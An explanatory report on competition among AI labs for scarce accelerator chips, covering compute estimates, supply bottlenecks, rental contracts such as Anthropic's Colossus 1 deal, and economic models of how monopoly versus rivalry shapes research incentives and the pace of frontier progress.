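# Competition Among AI Labs for Scarce Chips and the Pace of AI Progress

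## AI chips, algorithmic progress and the comparison with a single developer

AI labs are the companies and research divisions that build the most capable artificial intelligence models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete for customers and researchers, and they all draw on a limited supply of specialised chips. Suppose that three labs each hold a third of the available chips. Would AI improve faster or slower if one lab held them all? Competition may make the three labs work harder than a single lab would. But they may also run the same experiment three times, and none of them can start a training run that needs more than a third of the chips.

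### Accelerators and what labs do with them

The chips AI labs compete for are accelerators, processors built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, gives Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples. Training a language model sets billions of numbers, and answering a user's question applies them. Both tasks consist mainly of multiplications and additions, which an accelerator does in huge batches. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022 at about $34,000, can do roughly a quadrillion of these operations a second. A frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of such chips, and most labs want more than they can get.

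Compute means the amount of calculation that a stock of AI chips can do, or that a task uses. Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

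The total available to all the developers under comparison is the compute pool, written K. For the five American labs with the most compute, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, to which the last column adds each lab's share of the sum:

| Lab | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
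| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

These figures put K at about 6.1 million. A single developer with all of it would have about three and a half times the compute of OpenAI, the largest holder. The intervals are wide, and the shares have since changed because SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

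Labs use some of this compute for the final training run, which produces the model that the public sees. They also use it beforehand for experiments, which include trial runs at various sizes, generating artificial training data, and training whole models that the lab never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put the final runs at only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute spending in 2024. They found shares of 12.3% and 22.6% at Z.ai and MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese labs. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the computation than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

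Labs find better methods by running experiments, so research uses chips as well as researchers' time. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese lab DeepSeek's V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s. Excluding innovations that took almost no computation to test, the total computation used to develop a new method grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett's count omits failed experiments and unpublished innovations from closed labs, so the true total is larger.

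Another large part of compute goes to inference, which means running a finished model to answer customers' requests. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and R&D. Anthropic leans further towards research. In the first half of 2026, at most 27% of its compute spending went to serving paying customers and at least 66% to training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which draws on the company's prospectus.

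Safety research uses the same chips. It includes work on making models behave as their developers intend, understanding their internal workings and testing them for dangerous abilities. Anthropic found that this research used 6% of its R&D compute in one week of July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

A lab's research share, x, is the fraction of its compute that goes to improving capabilities. Multiplying Anthropic's two figures, 94% and 66%, gives an estimate of roughly 0.62 for its x. The estimate is rough because the 66% includes staff's everyday use of the company's own models, and because one week in July may not be typical.

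A chip that spends an hour answering customers' questions adds nothing to a training run in that hour. Albergotti (2025) reports in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* that Anthropic was using a million of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, mostly for inference. In the evening it switched some of them to training, and it paused those runs during the day, when customers' requests picked up again.

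Anthropic's prospectus describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and the company has spent years on software that assigns jobs to chips from four different designers, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. But cloud companies also sell the labs' models through their own services, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a lab may be unable to redirect that capacity to research.

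The same exclusion applies between labs, since OpenAI cannot use a chip while Anthropic is renting it. But any number of labs can use the same idea at once without depleting it.

### Algorithmic progress and added compute

A lab can improve its models by using more chips or by using its chips better. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a lab train a more capable model with the same compute, or an equally capable model with less.

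Suppose a lab trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 100 days, using a million chip-days. A year later, its researchers have a better training method that produces an equally good model with 250,000 chip-days, so training is four times as efficient. If the lab uses the full million chip-days with the new method, it gets a model that would have needed four million under the old one. Researchers would say that its effective compute is four million chip-days. If the lab also doubles its chips, effective compute rises to eight million chip-days, with a factor of four coming from better methods and a factor of two from more hardware.

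*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a formal version of this measure, the compute-equivalent gain f(C). The new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. In the example, f(C) is 4 when C is a million chip-days.

Gundlach and colleagues express the efficiency gain as a function rather than a fixed number because it can depend on how much compute a lab uses. Their main case is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, they attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they can account for (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes whose gains depend on compute, the move to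 the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

This is a long extrapolation, from experiments with at most about 10^18 arithmetic operations to training runs with as many as 10^23, a hundred thousand times as much compute. If it holds, the gain from better methods depends on how much compute a lab has, and the same idea could be worth less to a lab with a third of the total compute than to a lab with all of it. Any figure for algorithmic progress would then have to include the amount of compute it applies to.

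Estimates of the overall rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about five times a year and algorithmic efficiency two to six times. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten times a year for efficiency, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It warns that much of the gain may come from better training data, which counts as part of "methods" here, and not from algorithms in the strict sense. The wide interval reflects how little the labs disclose about the compute behind their models. Nearly all the estimates put the gain from methods at several times a year, the same order of magnitude as the gain from hardware, so rivalry could matter a good deal through either one.

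Falling prices are a poor substitute for these estimates, especially in a study of competition, because rivals also cut prices by accepting thinner margins. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year. After adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware, it estimates algorithmic progress at about threefold a year.

### The two cases

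Both cases start on the same date with the same compute pool K, researchers and known methods. In the rival case, n labs each hold K/n and decide separately what to work on. In the other, a single developer controls all of K and employs all the researchers. The outcome is the time until any model reaches a given level of capability. If a single developer would need 24 months, rivalry makes progress a third faster when three rivals need 18 months and a fifth slower when they need 30.

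The frontier is the highest capability that any developer has reached at a given date. Measuring how fast it advances requires a common scale, and labs have not settled on one. OpenAI's chief scientist proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower values mean better prediction. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he reports the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the company's recent models. These figures come from OpenAI's own test data, so comparing labs would require a shared test set.

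The frontier can advance at a very different speed from the field's average. Imagine three labs that score 100, 80 and 60 on some test and, a year later, 110, 105 and 100. The average has risen by 25 points and the frontier by 10. Followers improve quickly because they are working toward capabilities that others have already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability halves about every two months.

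Part of this catching up can come from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with about 3% of that model's training compute. But someone had to train the larger model first. A single developer has no followers, so the average and the frontier are the same. Comparing the average speed of three rivals with the speed of a single developer would therefore attribute to rivalry progress that is only catching up.

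The pool of chips may be fixed or growing. If it is fixed, K is the same in both cases, and any difference comes from how labs hold and use the chips. This is the cleaner thought experiment, but the actual supply is growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If the pool is growing, K can depend on how many labs are bidding. Suppose three rivals start with a million H100-equivalents each and their bidding triples the combined pool to nine million in a year, while a single developer would only have doubled it to six million. Each rival then has three million, half of what the single developer would have had, although the rivals together have 50% more. Rivalry might slow the frontier if K is fixed but speed it up if K can grow in response to bidding.

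A monopoly in selling AI also differs from unified control of research. One organisation could do all the research and license its models to many competing sellers. Something close to this already happens on a small scale, since cloud companies offer a lab's models while the lab also sells access directly. Several labs could also research independently and sell through one company.

A single developer that held every chip would by default control both AI research and sales, because serving customers also takes chips. A sales monopoly changes how much profit a better model brings, while unified research changes which experiments are run, how many chips they use, and who learns the results. If a government broke up only the sales monopoly, research would remain as centralised as before.

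Competition among labs can change the pace of frontier AI progress in six ways. First, the number of labs bidding for chips affects how many the makers build. Second, the incentive to do research can change because a new model brings a monopolist a different amount of extra profit than it brings a firm with competitors. Third, dividing the chips limits each lab to the experiments and training runs that fit on its own share. Fourth, copying determines how fast one lab's discovery reaches the others and how much work they repeat in the meantime. Fifth, competing labs may move chips between research, customers and safety work. Sixth, a lab with fewer chips has more reason to look for methods that need less compute.

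## How labs obtain chips and how rivalry changes the supply

Higher bids from rival labs can increase the supply of accelerators only if the companies that make and install them expand in response. An accelerator passes through several of these companies before a lab can use it, and some can expand much faster than others.

### From the factory to the lab

A company such as Nvidia or Google designs the chip. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer with about 90% of the world's most advanced capacity, makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feeds data to them. TSMC then joins logic and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that fabrication happens about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, and packaging about 8 weeks before. Cloud companies such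 as CoreWeave then install the chips in data centres. CoreWeave took about three months to do this in spring 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year.

In 2025 the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. Most of the other dies went into products such as phones, PCs and network equipment. A designer that wanted more logic dies could therefore outbid a phone maker, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) points out. But to get more packaging or memory, it had to wait for new production lines, because AI chips already used nearly all the existing capacity.

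Packaging limited chip supply the most in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC raised its packaging capacity from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, and the shortage moved to memory. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the lithography machines for them.

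### Who decides which lab gets the chips

Five cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the compute they use. Anthropic has rented mainly from Amazon and Google, so Google decides how much compute to rent to a competitor.

Long contracts settle most of the allocation in advance. Tom's Hardware lists the terms in Anthropic's prospectus, and these are the four largest agreements already in force:

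| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (Google TPUs) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only on default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026–July 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026–April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |

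Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon a minimum amount whether or not it uses the chips. It bought much of its present capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and it pays more per unit for extra compute at short notice. By November 2026 it had committed to spend about $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. A rival that wants more chips this year can bid only for those not already committed under such contracts.

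Smaller buyers face harder terms. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that cloud companies now require multiyear contracts, often with as much as 30% paid upfront. Some startups must also find someone to guarantee their payments. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reports that Amazon's customers have already reserved a significant part of the capacity of Trainium4, a chip due in 2027.

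Suppliers also turn away customers who would pay more. Nvidia has reportedly told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to firms outside China, and American export controls bar its best chips from the country. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* puts the price of a rack of B300 chips at about $600,000 internationally and $2.8 million in China. Open bidding would close most of that gap. In 2026, Meta considered supplying chips to Anthropic but decided against it for the time being.

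### Whether the labs share one fixed pool

The five leading American labs still use less than half of the world's AI compute. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Between 12 and 16 million of them were running, depending on how long installation takes. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) held roughly 20% to 30% of this running compute, and the labs inside Google and Meta held perhaps another 15%.

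The later medians put the five labs at 6.1 million H100-equivalents. This implies a similar share of the total, 38% if 16 million were running and 51% if only 12 million were. The rest served smaller AI developers, companies running openly available models, and systems that choose advertisements or recommend videos. The leading labs can therefore expand their chip supply faster than the world's stock grows for a while, by taking over chips that others use now.

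Epoch AI calculated how long labs could keep growing faster than the world's supply of compute. If OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their holdings every year while the world total triples, their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. If Google, Meta and SpaceXAI grow as fast, the five labs would go from a combined 38% to all of the world's compute in about 3.4 years. After that, they could grow only as fast as chipmakers and data-centre builders add capacity.

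Newer figures suggest an earlier date if the two companies keep up their pace. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, rather than threefold. At fourfold annual growth, the two labs' share would double in 1.6 years and pass half in a little over two. But Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the growth of OpenAI's spending at only threefold. If both companies' compute grew at that lower rate, their share would take nearly five years to double. Spending is also an imperfect guide to compute in a year when prices changed so much.

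Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will take half of all new compute by the end of 2027 and control most of the world's usable compute in 2028, according to *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, from the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

### Rental prices and the Colossus 1 deal

Renting chips became much more expensive in 2026, though not steadily. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing Ornn, which tracks compute prices, reports increases between January and October of 160% for Nvidia's H200, 120% for the newer B200 and 35% for the H100. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), also citing Ornn, gives increases of 143% for the H200 and 54% for the H100, and reports that H100 prices fell by about 23% before recovering in the spring. SemiAnalysis, which tracks one-year contracts, found a 60% rise for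 the H100 over twelve months.

These measures differ partly because compute has no single price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed transactions put an H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Prices also depend on the size of the order. SemiAnalysis reported that contract prices for B300 and GB300 chips fell 10% in November. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* recounts the reply from Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips but rising significantly for large blocks with fast connections. Musk both buys and sells in this market, so he has an interest in what others believe about it. But his distinction is plausible, because a large training run needs many chips that exchange data quickly.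 If he is right, frontier labs could face a worsening shortage while small users find chips more easily.

The scarcity has led competitors to do business with each other. In late March 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown visited Musk to negotiate for compute, after demand for Anthropic's coding product had outgrown the company's capacity. Quartz (2026) reported that in May Anthropic announced it would rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of power. The deal also covered part of a newer site, Colossus 2. Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By November the two companies had expanded the deal to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.

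xAI could spare Colossus 1 because it had already moved its own training to Colossus 2, as Musk explained in a post that Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, quotes. The older site also mixed several types of chip, which made it a poor fit for training xAI's Grok models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used*. By December Musk was looking for chips to rent himself. He wanted to answer Grok users' requests on other companies' hardware, so that the part of Colossus 2 he had not rented out could go to training.

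Epoch AI counts Colossus 1 as about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If that compute moves from xAI to Anthropic and the other end-2025 estimates stay the same, Anthropic's share of the five labs' compute rises from 19% to 24% and xAI's falls from 10% to 5%, while the pool K does not change.

Anthropic's access to these chips is not secure. Once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Musk has also claimed a right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

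### Three effects of rival bidding

When labs bid against each other, they may simply pay more for the same chips. Suppose three labs spend $20 billion each on a fixed supply of a million chips. Each chip costs $60,000 and each lab gets a third of them. If all three raise their budgets to $30 billion, the price rises to $90,000 and each lab still gets a third. The owners of the chips receive $30 billion more, and K does not change. Something like this happened in the H100 rental market in 2026, when customers who could not get newer chips bid up the price of the older model.

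Bidding can also move chips from weaker users to stronger ones. A startup at Y Combinator, a company that funds and advises new firms, needed 120 chips for a two-month training run and could not find a suitable contract, so Y Combinator set up its own cluster. Large companies can also shift chips internally. Meta used roughly half its compute for advertising and recommendation systems in mid-2025, and may have moved some of it to frontier AI when it tried to catch up with its rivals later that year. These transfers give the leading labs more chips without increasing the world's stock, so they cannot continue once those labs have most of it.

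Only new investment enlarges the world's stock of chips, and that investment has grown quickly. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces how one lab's demand turns into new capacity. Anthropic agreed to lease more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems for five years. Investors then committed $34.5 billion to a company created to buy the machines and repay them from Anthropic's lease payments. Broadcom, which supplies the systems, agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of this supported debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unsupported debt, which is repaid last, pays 8.5%. Other investors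 lent about $15.2 billion to build five data centres. Anthropic's annual revenue was running at less than $9 billion when it announced this programme, so it could not have paid for the construction from its own income.

Hardware makers have increased their investment much less than cloud companies have. Between 2024 and 2026, five large cloud companies tripled their planned capital spending to more than $750 billion. About 50 makers of chips, chipmaking tools and other hardware raised theirs by only half, Hindustan Times reports. TSMC planned to spend about $55 billion in 2026, up 34% on the year before. Its customers want more, but a chip factory takes years to build, and hardware makers fear having idle capacity if demand falls. Until they expand, much of the cloud companies' extra money will raise prices instead of output.

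None of these figures separates the effect of rivalry from the effect of demand for AI. A developer with a popular product and no rivals would also order chips, and investors would also lend against its leases. But rivalry adds another reason to order, because a lab that buys too little compute to serve all its customers will lose some of them to competitors. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) describes this danger. Fear of losing customers also leads some companies to sign contracts for more capacity than they need, which gives hardware makers reason to doubt that the orders will last.

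### What a single buyer could do

A monopsony is a market with one buyer, which can hold the price down by purchasing less. Suppose chipmakers need a higher price to produce more, because they must pay for extra shifts, less efficient equipment and new production lines. If Q is the number of chips sold in a year, in millions, let the price of each chip be

p = $10,000 + $2,000 × Q.

Suppose also that a chip is worth $30,000 to any lab. Many small labs would keep buying until the price reached $30,000, at 10 million chips. A single buyer would stop at 5 million chips and pay only $20,000 for each. To get more chips, it has to offer a higher price for all of them, so near a total of Q million, each additional chip costs it $10,000 + $4,000 × Q, which reaches $30,000 at 5 million.

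Three equal rivals fall in between, because each considers only how its purchases raise the price of its own chips. Each stops buying when

$10,000 + $2,000 × Q + $2,000 × Q/3 = $30,000,

so together they buy 7.5 million chips at $25,000 each. With n rivals the total is n/(n + 1) of what many small buyers would take. Each of the three labs therefore has 2.5 million chips, against 5 million for the single developer.

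The loss of output takes time to appear. If existing factories can make only 6 million chips this year, a single buyer that pays less may still get all 6 million, as long as the makers cover their running costs and have no better customer. But the lower price also reduces the profit that a new factory would earn, so chipmakers will build fewer factories, and the buyer will get fewer chips several years later.

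A real single developer would probably have less power over prices than this. Companies outside the five leading labs use around half or more of the world's AI compute, and chipmakers could sell to them instead. Phone and PC makers also compete for advanced logic dies. The suppliers have market power too. Nvidia's chips provide more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, and TSMC makes almost all advanced accelerators. A dominant seller that charges well above its costs can accept a lower price and still profit from making the same number of chips.

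A single developer could increase supply by promising to buy a fixed number of chips for ten years. Hardware makers hesitate to build new factories partly because they cannot tell which labs will still be ordering when the factories open. One large buyer with a reliable income could remove some of that doubt, whereas three rivals might each order enough chips to serve the whole market. The promise would have to be binding, because a buyer without competitors could otherwise demand a lower price once the factory was built.

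### A fixed pool for one year, a growing one over several

How much rivalry can enlarge the supply depends on how long the comparison runs. Epoch AI estimates these delays between deciding to obtain more compute and having it:

| Way to obtain more compute | Typical delay |
|---|---|
| Rent a small cluster | Close to zero |
| Buy tens of thousands of chips | About half a year |
| Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
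| Upgrade an existing chip factory | About 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Renting has since become slower for many buyers because cloud companies demand long contracts and deposits. But xAI built the first stage of Colossus in 122 days, so a determined company can shorten some of these delays. TSMC's chief executive says a new factory takes two to three years. Epoch AI's estimate is longer and includes permits and other preparation before construction.

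Over one year, then, new bids for chips mostly affect the price and who gets them, and have little effect on the world's supply. Supply still grows quickly, but the growth comes from factories and orders that predate this year's bidding. A single developer that took over the leading labs' compute would start the year with the same K as those labs combined and could use all of it on one project. It could also rent chips from weaker users, as the rival labs do.

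A faster-growing compute pool could offset part of that advantage over several years. If the pool grew 2.6-fold a year with three rivals bidding (which matches the recent growth of world compute) and 2.2-fold with a single developer (which is only an assumption), the three rivals together would have 18% more compute than the single developer after one year and 65% more after three years. Each rival would then have 55% of the single developer's compute, up from a third at the start, and would catch up only after about six and a half years.

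## Why a monopolist and a competitor invest differently in research

The compute pool limits how much research AI labs can do, but a lab also needs an incentive to spend its share on research. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of the economics of competition and innovation, defines this incentive as the profit a firm can earn if it invests in research minus the profit it would earn if it did not. A monopolist and a competitor can make different decisions about the same invention at the same research cost because they would earn different profits without investing.

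### The profit a new product replaces

Suppose a monopolist earns $60 million a year from its current product and would earn $100 million from a better one. The better product would add only $40 million a year to the monopolist's profit, because it would replace the current product. An outsider that earns nothing today would gain up to $100 million a year from the same invention. If the research costs the equivalent of $70 million a year, the outsider will pay for it and the monopolist will not.

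Kenneth Arrow made this argument in 1962, and economists now call it the replacement effect. He assumed that the monopolist faces no threat of entry and that the inventor has perfect, permanent protection from imitators.

The outsider gains the full $100 million only if the old product doesn't compete with the new one. Suppose instead that it does, that customers buy 100 − p units of a service at a price of p dollars, and that each unit costs $60 to supply. A monopolist maximizes its profit by charging $80, which sells 20 units and earns $400. If an invention cuts the cost to $40, the monopolist would charge $70, sell 30 units and earn $900, a gain of $500. An outsider with the same invention could not charge $70, because firms using the old method can sell at $60. It would charge just under $60, sell about 40 units and earn about $800. That is less than the monopolist's $900, but the outsider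 gains more from the invention because it had no profit before.

If the invention cuts the cost to $10, the most profitable price is $55, and firms using the old method cannot match it. Economists call such an innovation drastic. Either firm would earn $2,025 from it, but the monopolist already earns $400, so it gains $1,625 while the outsider gains the full $2,025.

The outsider's gain is 1.6 times the monopolist's for the smaller invention and 1.25 times for the larger one. The replacement effect weakens as the invention becomes more valuable relative to what the monopolist already earns, and AI labs expect future models to be worth far more than present ones. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) puts the market for generative AI at $3 billion in 2023 and cites projections from banks and consultancies that the technology could underpin 7–10% of the world's GDP within a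 decade. A single developer that earned $60 billion a year and expected its next generation of models to raise that to $1 trillion would gain $940 billion a year, 6% less than an outsider would. The replacement effect would matter much more for a small improvement to an existing chatbot.

Arrow analysed inventions that reduce costs, whereas a better AI model is also a new product. A monopolist can keep selling the old product to customers who will not pay for the new one, as AI labs do when they offer cheaper models alongside their best. Gilbert describes an economic model by Greenstein and Ramey (1998) in which selling both products makes the new one worth more to a monopolist than to a competitor. He concludes that competition is more likely to strengthen the incentive to innovate when it has already eroded profits on the old product and when the new product makes the old one obsolete.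 Competing AI labs nearly meet both conditions, since followers can soon match an existing model with much less compute. A single developer would have no followers, so it could keep earning from an old model for longer.

### Schumpeter's case for large firms

Joseph Schumpeter, writing in the 1930s and 1940s, thought that large firms offered a more stable base for research than small competitors. According to *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025), he also argued that firms will not risk innovating without the prospect of temporary monopoly profits.

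A firm's size affects its incentive to do research most when it can use an invention only in its own operations. Suppose three labs each spend $5 billion a year on answering customers' requests, and a new method would cut that cost by 10%. Each lab would save $500 million a year, while a single developer serving all the same customers would save $1.5 billion. If finding the method costs the equivalent of $1 billion a year, the single developer will look for it and none of the three rivals will, unless one of them can sell the method to the others.

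Patents make such sales possible because they let the inventor charge for a method without losing control of it. But AI labs protect many of their methods by keeping them secret, which makes them harder to license. Arrow allowed that monopoly might create better incentives for this one reason, but added that any such advantage must be weighed against the profits the monopolist already has (quoted in Shapiro 2012, *Competition and Innovation*).

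Gilbert reviewed empirical studies and found moderate support for the idea that large firms profit more from better production processes. He found little evidence that monopoly promotes new products, and some evidence that competition does. For AI, this suggests that a single developer might work harder on making inference cheaper, and competing developers on models with new abilities.

### A monopolist with something to lose

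Arrow assumed that no one else would compete with the monopolist to make the invention. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped this assumption in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). In their model, a monopolist and an outsider compete for a patent by spending on research, and whoever spends more always wins.

If the outsider patents the invention that cuts the cost from $60 to $40, it undercuts the monopolist, whose profit falls from $400 to zero. If the monopolist wins the patent, it earns $900. The monopolist will therefore spend up to $900 to win, while the outsider will spend no more than $800.

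| | Cost falls to $40 | Cost falls to $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Monopolist's gain if nobody else can invent | $500 | $1,625 |
| Outsider's gain | $800 | $2,025 |
| Monopolist's gain if the outsider would otherwise win | $900 | $2,025 |

The threat of entry nearly doubles the monopolist's incentive in the first column. The monopolist has more to gain than the outsider because it can keep the price at $70, while the outsider has to compete with the old method at $60. With the drastic innovation, the old method no longer limits the price, so the two firms have equal incentives.

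Jennifer Reinganum objected that research rarely works like an auction. In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, spending more raises a firm's chance of success without guaranteeing it. Until someone makes the discovery, the monopolist in the opening example earns $60 million a year. Making the discovery a year earlier therefore gains it only $40 million, unless the outsider was about to succeed anyway, while the outsider would gain $100 million. For this reason, Reinganum found that the monopolist invests less than the outsider in drastic innovations. Gilbert notes that this can reverse when the old product is a close substitute for the new one, and says it is easy to construct examples in which the monopolist invests more than twice as much as a potential entrant.

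Other papers changed the assumptions about entry. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that if firms can sell their patents, an outsider that is better at research always wins the race. Etro, in *Innovation by Leaders*, argues that free entry removes the replacement effect and leaves the incumbent with more incentive to invest than any outsider. If newcomers keep entering for as long as the race is profitable, an incumbent that holds back on research barely prolongs its existing profits, because another firm will soon replace it.

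No patent reserves the next AI model for whichever lab trains it first. Labs do have exclusive use of the chips they own or lease, so a dominant lab could try to keep rivals out by reserving chips. But the five leading American labs use less than half of the world's AI compute, and rivals could bid for the rest. Companies can also rent their chips to a lab with a better use for them, as xAI did when it rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Etro's assumption of free entry fits AI even less well, because a newcomer needs chips that its competitors have reserved years ahead.

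### Two models of a patent race

A patent race is a model in which firms invest in research and the first to succeed takes a prize. In Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, there are n identical firms, and each makes a single payment x at the start. The payment buys a success rate h(x), the firm's chance per month of making the discovery if nobody has made it yet. The first discovery then arrives after an average of

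1 / (n × h(x)) months.

When another firm joins the race, each existing firm has a smaller chance of winning but would still have to pay the full cost up front. Loury found that each firm therefore spends less. The additional firm more than makes up for these cuts, so the first success is expected sooner.

*Market Structure And Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) instead assumes that each firm pays a fixed entry cost plus a running cost that stops as soon as any firm succeeds. Another rival still lowers each firm's chance of winning, but it also shortens the time each firm expects to pay the running cost. Lee and Wilde found that each firm then spends at a higher rate, the opposite of Loury's result, and that the first success again comes sooner.

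A worked example shows the difference. Let the prize be $72 billion, let four times the spending double a firm's success rate, and leave out any preference for earlier profits. In Loury's model, each of n firms then spends

x = $72 billion × (n − 1) / (2n²).

In Lee and Wilde's model, each firm's monthly spending is proportional to ((n − 1)/(2n − 1))², where n is the number of firms. The calculation sets the productivity of research so that, with two firms, the expected time to a discovery is 24 months in either model.

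| Number of firms | Loury: each firm's single payment | Expected first success | Lee and Wilde: each firm's monthly spending | Expected first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9.0 billion | 24 months | $0.50 billion | 24 months |
| 3 | $8.0 billion | 17 months | $0.72 billion | 13 months |
| 4 | $6.75 billion | 14 months | $0.83 billion | 9 months |

Even in Lee and Wilde's model, a firm can expect to spend less over the whole race when there are more rivals. With two firms, each expects to spend $12 billion over 24 months. With three, each spends faster but expects to stop after 13 months, having spent $9.6 billion.

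Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon resemble Loury's single payment, while its cancellable agreement with SpaceXAI is closer to a running cost. But when a competitor releases a better model, AI labs keep their chips and start on their next one, so the saving that drives Lee and Wilde's result is mostly absent.

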